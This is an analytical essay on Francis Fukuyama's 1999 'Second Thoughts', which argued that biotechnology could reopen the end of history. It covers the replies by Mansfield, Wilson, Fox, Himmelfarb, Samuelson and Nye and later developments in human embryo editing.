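# Francis Fukuyama's 1999 Essay "Second Thoughts": Why History Cannot End While Science Continues

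## What Fukuyama meant by the end of history, and why he returned to it in 1999

"Second Thoughts: The Last Man in a Bottle" is an essay by the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, published in summer 1999 in *The National Interest*, a foreign-policy journal in Washington. Ten years earlier, the same journal had printed the article that made him famous, "The End of History?", in which he argued that liberal democracy, joined to a market economy, was the final form of human government. In "Second Thoughts" he stood by that judgement about politics, but conceded that history could not end while natural science kept advancing, because biotechnology might alter human nature.

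### The 1989 thesis

In early 1989 Fukuyama was thirty-six and worked on Soviet foreign policy at RAND, a research institute in California. The year before, he had read a speech in which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev supported the view that socialism meant competition. Keane (1999) reports in *On the road to Utopia?* that Fukuyama telephoned a friend and said, "If this is true, we've reached the end of history." The University of Chicago then asked him to lecture in a series on the decline of the West. He told Times Higher Education's *Outlook* that he agreed to lecture, but not about decline. Owen Harries, the editor of *The National Interest*, offered to publish the talk. The journal had a circulation of six thousand, according to Menand (2018) in *Francis Fukuyama Postpones the End of History*. The article came out a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, and the phrase remained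 in use.

Much of the early quarrel was about the word "history". Critics pointed to the killings in Tiananmen Square, or to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, as proof that history was continuing. In *The End of History and the Last Man*, the book that grew out of the article, Fukuyama (1992) answered that by History, with a capital H, he meant the development of political and economic institutions, from tribal societies through monarchies and feudal aristocracies to the modern state, rather than events. Both G. W. F. Hegel and Karl Marx thought this development would stop once mankind found a form of society that met its deepest longings, which Marx expected to be communism. In *After the "end of history"*, an afterword from 2006, Fukuyama says he started from the simple observation that by 1989 the process, if it was leading anywhere, was leading to what Marxists called bourgeois democracy.

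In *Have We Reached the End of History?*, the RAND version of the article, Fukuyama (1989) argued that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas and that its victory was still incomplete in the material world. He did not claim that every country had become a liberal democracy or soon would. He accepted that existing democracies had injustices, but attributed them to a failure to carry out the principles of liberty and equality rather than to a flaw in those principles.

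Only what Hegel and Marx called a contradiction would count against Fukuyama's thesis. A contradiction is a source of discontent so deep that the system cannot cure it and eventually collapses under it. Marx considered the steady impoverishment of the workers a contradiction because he expected it to end in revolution, whereas crime and budget deficits are only problems. Under this test, no single piece of news can refute the thesis, but the thesis is also very hard to confirm, because a fatal contradiction may stay hidden for a long time. Fukuyama himself notes that France just before 1789, Iran in the 1970s and Eastern Europe in the 1980s all looked stable to many observers.

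### Hegel, read through Kojève

Fukuyama took his reading of Hegel from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian émigré who taught a seminar on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* in Paris in the 1930s. Kojève held that history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussians at Jena and brought the principles of the French Revolution to Hegel's part of Germany. In his view, the later abolition of slavery, the extension of the vote to workers and women, and even two world wars only spread or completed principles that nobody could improve on. He called the final order the universal and homogeneous state. After the war he acted on his theory by leaving teaching to become an official in the French economics ministry. Menand recounts that he helped to set up the European Economic Community there and liked to say that he was presiding over the end of history. Kojève's ideas reached Fukuyama through Allan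 Bloom, who studied with Kojève in Paris and later taught Fukuyama at Cornell.

Kojève's interpretation of Hegel may not be accurate, as Fukuyama admits. He writes of a composite philosopher, "Hegel-Kojève", and says that the ideas interest him more than whose they are. That seems fair, though it means that he cannot appeal to Hegel's authority, and he says that he does not want to.

The article "The End of History?" was idealist in the philosophical sense. In it Fukuyama followed Hegel in treating consciousness as the cause of material change, and he mocked a "Wall Street Journal school" that explained everything by material incentives. Science had only a small part in the article, but in his 1992 book he gave a leading role in the argument to modern natural science, meaning the cumulative body of scientific knowledge and the technology it yields. So the flaw that he attributed to the article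 in 1999 belongs more to the book.

### How science drives History

History can have a direction only if something repeatedly pushes societies the same way and something carries earlier gains forward. Fukuyama finds only one human activity that does both, which is science. Science builds on itself, so a physics undergraduate today knows facts about nature that Newton could not have known, whereas nobody can show that Rauschenberg was a better painter than Michelangelo just because he came later. Once Europeans had worked out the scientific method in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, people of any culture could use it.

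Science changes societies through war. A state that wants to stay independent has to match its rivals' weapons, which requires taxes, a central administration, schools and somewhat weaker ties to clan and region. Prussia reformed itself after its defeat at Jena. The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II destroyed his own palace guard and opened secular schools. After the American Commodore Perry arrived with better naval guns, Japan replaced the samurai with a conscript army and made education compulsory. Fukuyama adds Gorbachev's reforms, since Soviet leaders feared that they could not keep up with American microelectronics.

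The other route is economic. Technology sets what Fukuyama calls a horizon of production possibilities, and any society that wants to reach it must organise labour in roughly the same way. Industry needs cities, because skilled workers gather there, as well as people who can move between jobs and large organisations that hire on training rather than kinship. He argues that apartheid in South Africa broke down partly because it rested on the belief that black industrial workers could live permanently in the countryside. He also thinks the process favours capitalism. Soviet planners could build steelworks, but without market prices managers could not tell which investments made sense, and the planners had no good way to encourage innovation in ordinary goods.

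Fukuyama devotes a chapter to whether a society could get off this path. He argues that deliberately giving up technology would make a rich country poor, and its citizens would see their neighbours living better. Freezing technology at its present level would raise the question of who decides which inventions to allow. Even after a nuclear war, the survivors would remember the scientific method, and peaceful states would have to keep up with ambitious ones. He concludes that only the annihilation of the human race would be likely to make science disappear.

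All this makes modern economies resemble one another, but it does not produce democracy. Fukuyama insists that the economic account leads only to "the gates of the Promised Land." Americans chose democracy in 1776, before they had industry. Bismarck's Germany and Meiji Japan had industry without democracy, as did Singapore when Fukuyama was writing.

### The struggle for recognition

Fukuyama turns to psychology for the missing step. In the *Republic*, Plato divides the soul into desire, reason and thymos, usually translated as spirit or spiritedness. Fukuyama argues that thymos makes people demand that others acknowledge their worth. People feel anger when others rate them too low, shame when they fall short of their own standard, and pride when others judge them rightly. Desire and reason can explain why people build factories, but not why someone who already eats well would risk prison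 for the right to vote.

In Kojève's reading, Hegel explains history through this demand. Two "first men" meet, and each wants the other to recognise him as a human being and not as an animal, so each risks his life to prove that he is more than his instinct to survive. If either dies, neither gets recognition. If one gives in from fear of death, he becomes a slave and the other a master. Neither is satisfied, because the slave has no recognition and the master has it only from someone he does not regard as fully human. In Fukuyama's telling, this dissatisfaction undermines one unequal society after another until the American and French revolutions make the former slaves their own masters. Citizens then recognise one another as equals, and the state recognises them all by granting rights. If recognition is what people were fighting for, and everyone now has it equally, there is no further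 stage to move to.

This is plainly a fable as an account of early human life, and Fukuyama treats the first man as a thought experiment, like the "state of nature" in Hobbes or Rousseau. His reliance on thymos is a more serious problem. Menand, reviewing a later book in which Fukuyama uses the idea again, objects that Socrates associates thymos with children and dogs, whose reactions reason must control, and that it normally means the way people bristle at disrespect. That reaction is quite different from a settled demand for equal rights, and people can just as well feel wounded pride on behalf of a nation or a faith. Fukuyama grants this, and calls nationalism and religion less rational forms of recognition because they depend on arbitrary distinctions between groups. But his argument then depends heavily on a standard of rationality that has to come from Hegel, since Plato's psychology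 does not provide one.

### Why the thesis needs both

Fukuyama's argument needs both science and the desire for recognition. Science without that desire leads to a modern economy under any government that can run one. The Point quotes Fukuyama's admission that this logic alone could lead "equally well to a bureaucratic-authoritarian future as to a liberal one". People wanted recognition even under the pharaohs, so the desire alone does not clearly explain why the demand for it succeeded in so many places within two centuries, or why a later age would not lose those gains.

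Fukuyama links the two through education and wealth. Industrial societies have to educate their people, and educated, better-off people begin to ask for status as well as income. This is how he explains why Spain, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich under authoritarian rule and then became democracies. In the 2006 afterword, he put the threshold at about $6,000 of income per head. Above that level, a country is likely to have a property-owning middle class and a complex civil society, and pressure for democracy comes from below. He called this a strong correlation, not a law. Rustin, in *No Exit from Capitalism*, reads the book as claiming that democracy is the political arrangement best suited to capitalist development, with a separate argument from human nature alongside. The book is more guarded than that, since it allows that authoritarian states may often grow faster and holds that people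 almost never choose democracy for economic reasons.

### The last man

Fukuyama closed the 1989 article by suggesting that the time after the end of history might be sad, with technical problem-solving replacing the courage and idealism of the old struggles. He developed this idea in the fifth and final part of the book, which is built on Friedrich Nietzsche's figure of the last man, a comfortable person who calculates his long-term interest, satisfies his small wants and feels no shame at wanting nothing higher.

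If thymos is part of human beings, and some people want to be recognised as superior and not merely as equals, then a society that recognises everyone equally will not fully satisfy them. Fukuyama finds this Nietzschean objection more powerful than the Left's complaint that capitalism still leaves the poor unrecognised. People who dread becoming last men might become first men again and fight for prestige, this time with modern weapons.

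Fukuyama had himself identified a serious candidate for a contradiction in liberal democracy in the book, but few readers noticed. In 2026 he published another book, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, partly to correct the impression that he had been a cheerleader. He was still complaining in Prospect's *Francis Fukuyama interview in the realm of the last man* about the millions who "never read beyond my title".

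### A driver with no end point

The book had another difficulty, though Fukuyama did not treat it as one. Science drives the historical process and does not stop, so it is unclear why institutions should stop changing. Fukuyama himself describes industrialisation as "a continuously evolving process without a clear end point", and cites the sociologist Daniel Bell's figures to show that it is speeding up. The average gap between an invention and the recognition of its commercial use fell from 30 years in 1880–1919 to 9 years in 1945–1967.

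The book contains the materials for an answer. Technology can keep changing while institutions stay the same, provided that the institutions suit the people who live under them and that those people don't change. Fukuyama comes close to saying this when he asks how anyone could know that History is over. He argues that we need a standard outside history, because an apparent lack of rivals to liberal democracy may be deceptive. The only standard available, he says, is human nature, the permanent attributes of "man as man". Hegel thought that man makes his own nature over time, but Fukuyama replies that there must still be some structure within which man does this. By this standard, History has ended if liberal democracy fully satisfies human beings in their most essential characteristics.

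That answer holds only while science is limited to changing the world around human beings, with inventions such as rifles, railways and semiconductors. If science can also change people's essential characteristics, the standard changes too, and people's satisfaction today doesn't show that they will be satisfied later. The chapter on whether mankind could give up science adds to the problem. To show that nobody can turn science back, it points to rivalry between states and the question of who would decide which inventions to permit. Those arguments apply equally to anyone who wants to stop science before it reaches human nature.

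Prospect's *After humanity* reports that the one criticism of his thesis Fukuyama found convincing was that history could not end if science was still making dramatic discoveries.

### The retrospective of 1999

In early 1999, as Fukuyama recalls in the preface to his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Harries, the editor who had published the original article, asked him for a ten-year retrospective. *Second thoughts* (1999) appeared in issue 56 of The National Interest, where it and six replies fill pages 15 to 44. The replies, collected as *Responses to Fukuyama*, are by the political philosopher Harvey Mansfield, the biologist E. O. Wilson, the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, the anthropologist Robin Fox, the columnist Robert J. Samuelson and the political scientist Joseph Nye.

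The *International Herald Tribune* ran an extract of the essay on 6 July, and The Independent, a British daily, published a condensed version by Fukuyama, *The end of history?* (1999). In it, he noted that critics had regularly demanded that he reconsider his view, hoping he would recant. He wrote that nothing in world politics or economics over the previous ten years had changed his conclusion about liberal democracy and markets, but that his argument for it was "fundamentally flawed".

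## The argument of "Second Thoughts", step by step

In 1999 Fukuyama withdrew his proof that History leads to liberal democracy and stops there, but he kept his judgement that nothing better is available. He therefore conceded less than the words "fundamentally flawed" suggest. He defended that judgement before turning to biotechnology. His condensed version in The Independent covers the whole argument but omits several sentences on biotechnology that appear in the Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, a digest of the full essay and its replies.

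### What he did not concede

In the early 1990s, critics of Fukuyama's thesis mostly pointed to nationalism and ethnic war in the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Somalia. Others named possible rivals to liberal democracy, such as Islamic theocracy or the "soft" authoritarianism of some Asian states. Fukuyama answered that he had only claimed that an evolutionary logic would lead the most advanced countries to liberal democracy and markets. Serbia and Iran stood outside that process, so he did not regard them as serious counter-examples. The reply is fair, because a war in Bosnia is not evidence against a claim about the most advanced countries. The thesis would be in trouble if one of those countries gave up liberal democracy for a system its people preferred.

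He took the financial crises of the later 1990s more seriously, because they threatened the mechanism itself. Mexico, Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and Russia had all suffered from joining the global economy, a step he expected modernising countries to take. If the motor of historical change was broken, he wrote, the idea of progress in history would need rethinking. Some people thought it was broken. The Los Angeles Times' *Markets Run Into Old Foe* described a "resumption" of history in January 1999, and listed the prime ministers of Malaysia and Russia and the financier George Soros among those complaining of a crisis of global capitalism.

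Fukuyama's first reason for thinking the motor was intact was that no other development model promised better results than globalisation. The Asian crisis had discredited its main competitor, the "Asian development model". He therefore classed the crisis and Russia's stalled reforms as failures that policy could correct, or, in the terms of his 1992 book, as problems rather than contradictions. This is a reasonable judgement of globalisation's competitors in 1999, but it does not establish that global markets are stable, since a system without rivals can still break down.

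The other reason was technology. Telephones, fax machines, radio, television and the internet had reached the remotest places, so no country could cut itself off from outside information, and individuals gained power. Information technology was Fukuyama's example of a new technology that strengthens liberal democracy. In his interview with Keane that June, he added an economic argument. Complex technology takes so much knowledge to manage that economic decisions have to be decentralised through markets. "It also means democracy," he said. This goes further than his own book, where the economic logic led to markets but not to democracy.

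### The concession, premise by premise

Put in order, the concession has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Modern natural science drives History.
2. Science has no end, so it will go on producing new technology.
3. Liberal democracy is final because it fits human nature, which is fixed and which defeated every earlier attempt to make a new kind of person.
4. Biotechnology will soon be able to succeed where those attempts failed.
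5. Human History will therefore close, and a posthuman history will begin.

The claim that science drives History comes from the 1992 book. Fukuyama wrote that only one of his hundreds of commentators had seen that this claim implies History cannot end "as long as modern natural science has no end". He does not name that commentator in The Independent.

Fukuyama based his claim that human nature is fixed on the record of revolutions. Since 1789, he argued, one doctrine after another had promised a human being free of the old prejudices and limits, and by the end of the twentieth century these experiments had collapsed. He explained why in a May 2002 talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future* at the Carnegie Council in New York. People, he said, are altruistic mainly towards their relatives and a narrow circle of friends, so a state that abolishes private property and puts itself above the family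 demands feelings they do not have. His list of failures ran from the French Revolution through Bolshevism and the Chinese Revolution to Cambodia.

Human nature was already the standard in Fukuyama's 1992 book, but it became central in "Second Thoughts". Robin Fox, whose reply appears with those of Mansfield and colleagues, quotes Fukuyama as arguing that the Hegelian theory must be "underpinned by reference to human nature". Judging by E. O. Wilson's reply, Fukuyama meant the term statistically, as a preponderance of inherited temperaments and abilities. In that sense, human nature could be changed only by widespread use of a technology, not by altering a few individuals.

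The revolutions are weaker evidence than Fukuyama suggests. In 1992 he had explained the Soviet failure partly by the lack of market prices, which would have caused the same difficulty even if people were completely unselfish. To the extent that communism failed for this reason, its collapse is weak evidence about human nature. If selfishness was the main obstacle, the premise has better support, but then biotechnology might one day make communism workable by making people less selfish, and liberalism's victory would hold only for people as they are now.

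"Second Thoughts" presents biotechnology as a better tool for reshaping people than earlier governments had. According to The Wilson Quarterly, Fukuyama expected genetic engineering to make possible "a new type of human being" within the next few generations. For example, he thought it might become possible "to breed less violent people", or people without a tendency to crime. He returned to the comparison in an interview with Joseph Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, which The Jolly Swagman Podcast released on 31 July 2025. He said that governments that wanted obedient people used to put them in labour camps and feed them propaganda, and human nature resisted, but that future governments may have much more powerful tools.

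His other examples were drugs already in use. Ritalin is a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention disorders, often to children, and Prozac is an antidepressant. Fukuyama called their widespread use a foretaste of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the 1932 novel about a society that manufactures contented citizens. Neither drug changes anyone's genes, but both bear on his argument because they alter temperament and people take them without any dictator's order. According to Mansfield's reply, Fukuyama wondered whether someone who takes such a drug is still the same self. In Spiked's *'I have not jumped off the modernity boat'* (2002), he also argued that some children on medication could have learned to look after themselves through ordinary character-building, and that treating their conduct as a medical problem teaches them that they are not responsible for it.

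Fukuyama's argument requires people not only to be able to alter human nature but to do so widely, and the drugs he discusses are some evidence that they would. According to Gertrude Himmelfarb's summary of the essay in her reply, biotechnology is hard to control partly because it gathers momentum and partly because its immediate benefits may outweigh concerns about where it leads. A parent who wants a calmer child, for example, doesn't intend to create a new species. The change could plausibly happen without anyone intending it, but two popular medicines are weak evidence that people would accept heritable changes as readily.

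When Fukuyama writes that science will "abolish" mankind, he means that it will end human nature, which he calls "mankind as such", a phrase from Kojève. He expects beings descended from us to carry on, but without the genetically controlled behaviour that, in his account, has characterised people since they were hunter-gatherers. This troubles him because any idea of just political arrangements now rests on an understanding of human nature. If people design that nature themselves, they enter "God's own realm", with powers for both good and evil.

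### Which premise carries the weight

Endless science does not by itself displace liberal democracy. If every future invention had the political effects that Fukuyama saw in the fax machine and the internet in 1999, each would make censorship harder and central planning less practical. Science would never stop, and liberal democracy would become more secure with every decade. This scenario is coherent, and it resembles the recent past as Fukuyama saw it. In the Carnegie talk, he said that the information technology revolution "has been quite supportive of democratic values" and had helped to bring down the failed revolutionary experiments. The preface to *Our Posthuman Future*, quoted in Christianity Today's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), also treats the information revolution as having favoured liberal democracy.

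The argument doesn't require science to continue forever. If all research stopped the day after a laboratory learned to alter human temperament, the threat to liberal democracy would be just as great. The open-endedness of science is a reason to expect surprises, but not to expect that one of them will be control over human nature, let alone that it will come soon. For that, Fukuyama relies on a forecast about biology.

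So the argument depends on the premise that liberal democracy is final because it fits a fixed human nature. Fukuyama wrote in his 2002 book, as quoted by the book-review site Brothers Judd, that human nature "shapes and constrains the possible kinds of political regimes". A technology that changes human nature therefore reopens the question of whether liberal democracy is final.

Even if the premises hold, they show only that liberal democracy would lose its proof of finality, not that a successor would replace it. Altered people might still be happiest under liberal democracy. *Natural Right and Biotechnology*, in the Claremont Review of Books, raises the related question of why we should not alter human nature to satisfy everyone. In principle, engineers could alter people to suit liberal democracy.

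*Toch een einde aan de geschiedenis?*, a July 1999 column in the Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad, points out that Fukuyama might be admitting to the wrong mistake. If a new type of human being appears, history as we have known it, the ideological development of mankind, does end. His claim that liberal democracy has won for good is then the one in doubt. This seems right. Fukuyama says that he was wrong about the end of History but is still right about liberal democracy, yet on his own premises biotechnology would end human History and leave the future of liberal democracy open.

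### What would happen if thymos grew weaker

To judge the argument, suppose that a drug or a gene edit reduced thymos, so that people felt less anger when others slighted them and less pride in their standing, but left their appetites and intelligence unchanged. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that thymos is a single trait that a chemist could reduce, though neither Plato nor Fukuyama shows this.

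In Fukuyama's account, thymos led South Koreans to demand democracy as they grew richer. If thymos were reduced throughout the population, the country would still industrialise, because that depends on desire and reason, but its citizens would have much less motive to risk prison for the vote. An authoritarian government that kept them safe and prosperous would no longer face the discontent that Fukuyama expects to bring such governments down.

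Some demand for rights would remain. A person without pride would still not want the police to take his house or lock him up without cause, and he could work out that courts and written laws protect him. But he would have no reason to insist on equal standing for its own sake. He might accept a legal order that protected everyone's property but let only a few people vote, provided that it worked.

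Liberal democracy could survive this too, perhaps more easily than before. The treatment would also calm the people who cannot bear to be merely equal, whom Fukuyama feared at the end of his 1992 book. Both regimes would be stable, and human nature would no longer give either an advantage. That is enough to undermine Fukuyama's original thesis that only liberal democracy satisfies people fully.

The outcome is worse if only some people receive the treatment. If the slave in Hegel's story lost the wish for recognition, he would not object to being a slave. Fukuyama told Walker that compliance was a likely target for genetic engineering, because all societies want people who follow rules and do not cause trouble. He also said that liberalism and democracy both depend on the premise of human equality, and that this premise could not hold once people accepted that there were different categories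 of human being.

A change made by a pill is less lasting than one made by editing the germline (the cells that pass genes to offspring), because a germline edit reaches every descendant. Somebody who stops taking a pill may get his temper back, and his children never lose theirs. A government that relied on pills would have to keep supplying them to each new generation, and a lapse might bring the old demands back. Ritalin and Prozac are better as illustrations of Fukuyama's argument than as evidence for it, because a posthuman history in the full sense needs heritable change.

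A drug could also satisfy thymos instead of weakening it. If a tablet made people feel they were worth something, they would no longer need to struggle for recognition from others. Fukuyama came close to this thought in an interview with the Catalan-language magazine El Temps (2002). Speaking of Napoleon and Beethoven, he said that pills would quickly put an end to deep feelings, great longings and the desire for what one does not yet have. When the interviewer questioned the examples, he replied that good and bad qualities are linked. Our ape ancestors learned to cooperate in groups, and the groups then began to compete, as chimpanzees and street gangs still do. By the same reasoning, an attempt to breed less violent people might also produce people who are less loyal or less willing to object to injustice.

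The 1999 argument does not settle whether withholding equal rights from altered people who do not want them would wrong those people. It would by the standard of our nature, though perhaps not by theirs, but then our nature has to be a standard for beings who no longer share it. In *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, Walker doubts that preserving liberal democracy should be an end in itself if it is good because it suits human nature. Showing that liberal democracy depends on human nature does not establish that human nature is worth keeping, so Fukuyama needs a further argument for that.

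### Did he mean any technology?

All this assumes a narrow reading, in which History reopens because human nature is altered. Fukuyama rejected that reading when Walker offered it, answering, "I didn't say it was just genetic engineering." He said he had argued that "technology in general was the driver of history", and that political forms could therefore stop changing only if technology did. Walker then asked whether the technology had to alter human nature, and Fukuyama said no.

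He supported this broad reading with the example of nineteenth-century industrialism. It required large factories and mass production, which concentrated power and strengthened centralised government. People first expected the internet to spread information and therefore power. Both technologies affected which political systems were viable, though neither changed human genes.

The 1999 text gives some support to both readings. In the first half of the sentence that states the flaw, Fukuyama writes without qualification that History must go on while science does. Taken alone, this is the broad reading. In the second half, he writes that science is about to abolish mankind, and his closing prediction of a posthuman history depends on that claim. This supports the narrower reading, since faster computers or better engines would not end *human* history. His later statements mostly support the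 narrower reading too. BioEdge's *A Bioethics Challenge at the End of History* quotes his 2006 afterword, in which he listed the ability to "manipulate ourselves biologically" as one of four challenges to his thesis and said it might make new forms of politics possible.

The interview helps explain the emphasis on biology. Fukuyama recalled leading a study group in Washington in the 1990s on the political effects of information technology and biotechnology, and thinking then that biotechnology would matter more. A RAND report summarises what was apparently the same group, which met in 1998 and 1999 to discuss the governance of both technologies. He still told Walker that biotechnology was in a way more fundamental, because it could alter human nature rather than behaviour. So his 2025 correction widens the 1999 argument but keeps the distinction that the narrow reading depends on.

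The broad reading has a basis in Fukuyama's theory of History. In a 2007 talk, *'The End of History' Revisited*, he said that science leads directly and reliably to economic progress, but that economic progress leads less directly and reliably to liberal democracy. A new technology could weaken that second connection without changing people themselves. For instance, if it allowed a central authority to run a complex economy well, Fukuyama would lose one of his reasons for expecting markets and democracy to prevail.

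But the two readings put different things at risk. Under the broad one, an authoritarian state with superior technology might outcompete the democracies while its subjects still wanted recognition and did not get it. Liberal democracy could then lose and still be the system that suits human beings best, and the victorious state would contain a contradiction by Fukuyama's own test. Only a change in human nature could remove that dissatisfaction at its root. The broad reading also fits awkwardly with his most recent account of what drives History. In *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he describes the struggle for recognition, rather than material interest, as the engine of progress. A new machine does not change what people want from one another merely by changing how they produce things.

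## The six published replies, and how the forecast has fared

The columnist Robert Samuelson, whose reply appeared with those of Mansfield and colleagues, called the essay's discussion of biotechnology fascinating but "thoroughly disconnected from the rest of the argument". He suspected that Fukuyama wanted to admit that his original exercise was futile without agreeing with his critics. Samuelson accepted that History cannot end while science continues, but thought that many other things were equally uncertain. For example, global markets lacked the institutions that steady national ones, and ageing populations would force rich democracies to cut benefits sharply or accept much higher taxes or deficits.

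Biotechnology does matter to the rest of the argument, because Fukuyama judges liberal democracy by whether it satisfies human nature. A pension crisis could bring down a democracy without changing what kind of government suits people. Samuelson's complaint is stronger against the broad reading Fukuyama gave Walker in 2025, in which any technology can reopen History. If genetics is not a special case, it is hard to see why ageing or financial panics should not count too. Fukuyama himself used one of Samuelson's examples when he told Walker that longer lives had already produced "something of a crisis", since roughly half of people past their mid-eighties have a chronic degenerative disease.

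Joseph Nye left the discussion of Hegel and biotechnology to others. He expected that long before anyone changed human nature, "something unexpected may break the bottle", and he asked whether "grand terrorism" might make people demand intrusive government. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came two years later. Fukuyama admitted to Walker that the internet had also been far more disruptive than he imagined in the 1990s, and said it had destroyed the shared facts that democracies need. Nye was right that unexpected events would come before any change to human nature, though like Fukuyama he had expected the internet to favour democracies over authoritarian states.

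### Whether human nature is fixed

Robin Fox attacked Fukuyama's account of human nature, on which the whole argument rests. The original article in The National Interest (1989) credited Hegel with seeing man as "the product of his concrete historical and social environment" rather than as a set of fixed natural attributes. By 1999 Fukuyama needed one attribute, thymos, to stay fixed. Fox accused him of contradicting himself, since human nature had to be malleable for History to produce liberal democrats, but fixed for thymos to lead people to liberal democracy.

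The article and the essay do contradict each other, but Fukuyama had changed his mind by 1992, when he made permanent human nature his standard. One can also coherently believe that people have a fixed desire and that History changes how they can satisfy it. In June 1999 Fukuyama told Keane that human beings have "a certain fixed nature", in which he included the desire for private property and psychological differences between men and women.

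That answer leads to Fox's better point, which is that if thymos is fixed, many other inherited attributes may be fixed too, and some of them may work against liberal democracy. Even the struggle for status is not especially human, since chimpanzees have it, as does every sexually reproducing species that competes for mates. To show that liberal democracy satisfies people fully, Fukuyama would have to test it against all of these attributes, not just thymos.

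Fox also objected that the period Fukuyama calls History is too short. It covers about five thousand years, whereas our ancestors made the first tools at least three and a half million years ago. Fox considers recorded history less than a blip, a stretch of good weather between ice ages, and thinks evolution will continue whatever happens to liberal democracy. This is true but does little to weaken Fukuyama's thesis, because a short development can still reach an end, and natural evolution is too slow to unsettle governments within a few centuries. The earlier ages matter more as evidence about human nature, which took shape then, so Fox reasonably wants people to find out what they have inherited before they tinker with it.

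### Popper's argument about prediction

Fox regards Fukuyama's concession as a special case of the philosopher Karl Popper's argument against historicism, the belief that history follows a course people can discover and predict. In Fox's summary, "one cannot predict changes in the conditions of change."

The course of History depends partly on science. Nobody can predict what scientists will discover, because anyone who could state a discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can know that the present political order is the last one, however few rivals it has today.

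This argument goes further than Fukuyama did. It would hold even if biotechnology failed, since some other discovery might upset politics. It also counts against the second half of his concession, because if future science is unpredictable, he cannot be sure that genetic engineering will produce a new type of human being within a few generations. His posthuman history is then as doubtful as his end of history was. He can fairly reply that short-range forecasts from known biology are more reliable than forecasts about all of science.

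In his 2006 afterword, Fukuyama denied that his theory was a rigid determinism like Marxism. He described it as a set of underlying forces that should leave more democracy at the end than at the beginning. This answers critics who thought he had claimed certainty, but it does not answer Popper, because a force can weaken or reverse when its conditions change. By 2025 he sounded closer to Popper. When Walker asked him about artificial intelligence, he replied that Thomas Edison would probably have foreseen almost nothing of how electricity would be used over the next hundred years.

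### Whether the drugs make a new kind of person

Harvey Mansfield thought Ritalin and Prozac were important but denied that they could create a new type of human being. He thought they help to complete the last man, because Ritalin calms the high spirits of boys and Prozac lifts the low spirits of women, leaving everyone with the same even temper. He argued that people who feel neither joy nor despair are diminished, even though such feelings are often mistaken or excessive.

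Mansfield is right about the drugs, whose effects are "not heritable", as Fukuyama told Walker. The history of Ritalin also supports Mansfield. The drug had existed since the 1940s, as Spiked pointed out in 2002, but had come into widespread use only recently, so its availability cannot explain the demand. Fukuyama partly agreed, since he attributed the trend to the last man as well as to advances in drugs. However, Mansfield did not discuss altering genes, so his reply rebuts Fukuyama's examples but not his forecast.

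Mansfield's last point is a stronger objection. He argued that people cannot be satisfied without something above them to admire, and that the well-adjusted modern self therefore fails to satisfy human nature. If he is right, liberal democracy is not final even for people as they are now, and the end of history is in question even without biotechnology. Fukuyama had raised much the same doubt in 1992 and never fully resolved it.

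### Wilson's case that people will refuse

E. O. Wilson, the only biologist among the six, said that he had raised the problem himself in *On Human Nature* (1978). He found Fukuyama's definition of human nature too thin. Wilson defined human nature as inherited regularities in the way minds develop, which he calls epigenetic rules, rather than as the genes or the customs that all cultures share. One such rule is the Westermarck effect, in which two people who live closely together during the first thirty months of either one's life later lack sexual interest in each other. Every other primate species whose sexual behaviour researchers have studied closely shows the same effect, so the rule is probably millions of years older than *Homo sapiens*.

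Redesigning such rules would be difficult for several reasons. Many genes usually contribute to a single trait, and some alter the effects of others (epistasis). Nearly every gene also contributes to more than one trait (pleiotropy). "You cannot do just one thing," Wilson wrote. He expected scientists to finish sequencing the human genome within a decade, but thought a full account of how genes produce traits was probably generations away.

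He suspected that by the time scientists understood the risks, a moral argument would keep humanity from going beyond "gene therapy and minor enhancement". In his view, the epigenetic rules are the essence of humanity, so people would never choose to become posthuman.

Fukuyama agrees with Wilson about the danger. In the Walker interview he named unanticipated consequences as probably one of the most powerful risks, because human emotions are the product of hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. They disagree about whether people will refuse enhancement, and Wilson's genetics does not settle that. Danger is a reason to wait that weakens as knowledge improves. The case for refusing then depends on the moral argument, and Wilson does not explain why an ambitious parent or government would heed it. He also treats a change towards taller, brighter and more sociable people as far less serious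 than losing our humanity, without saying where the line between them falls. Many minor enhancements could add up to a different human nature even if no generation chose one.

Gertrude Himmelfarb, by contrast, welcomed Fukuyama's turn to biotechnology as an "important corrective". Her reply begins with a story about a distinguished historian who assured students, early in the Second World War, that nationalism was dying. She used the story to question Fukuyama's confidence in liberal democracy, but not his forecast about biotechnology, which deserves the same suspicion.

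### Three edited children

Fukuyama's forecast covered the next few generations, and by 2026 only about one had passed. Nobody has yet produced a new type of human being, but it is too early to say he was wrong.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins, Lulu and Nana, whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. According to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), he worked outside national regulations and breached the rules on informed consent. The technology site Futurism noted that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua later confirmed a third edited baby when it reported his sentence. USC's *Build-A-Baby* describes his experiment as the only publicly known case in which edited embryos led to births.

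Walker asked Fukuyama whether he had expected more such children by 2025. Fukuyama was not sure he had, but said, "it's going to happen." He thought such experiments still faced fairly high barriers but were an obvious path for somebody with a lot of money and ambition.

The three children are weak evidence for Fukuyama's forecast, since He Jiankui tried to change their resistance to one virus, not their temperament. They are better evidence about whether scientists will restrain themselves. One determined scientist ignored an international consensus, which should worry anyone who relies on Wilson's moral argument, but he went to prison, and many scientists called for a moratorium.

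Techniques have improved since then. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA into another, with a far lower risk of chromosome errors than the older CRISPR-Cas9 method, according to the University of Cambridge. In 2026 Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge used it to study the NANOG gene in human embryos. At Columbia University, Dieter Egli's team edited a gene that regulates cholesterol and two genes for fetal haemoglobin in single-cell human embryos. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes scientists' fears that the United States is growing more accepting of enhancement. Štěpán Jeřábek, who worked on the Columbia study, cautioned in a statement from his institute, IOCB Prague, that researchers must answer many safety questions before considering clinical use.

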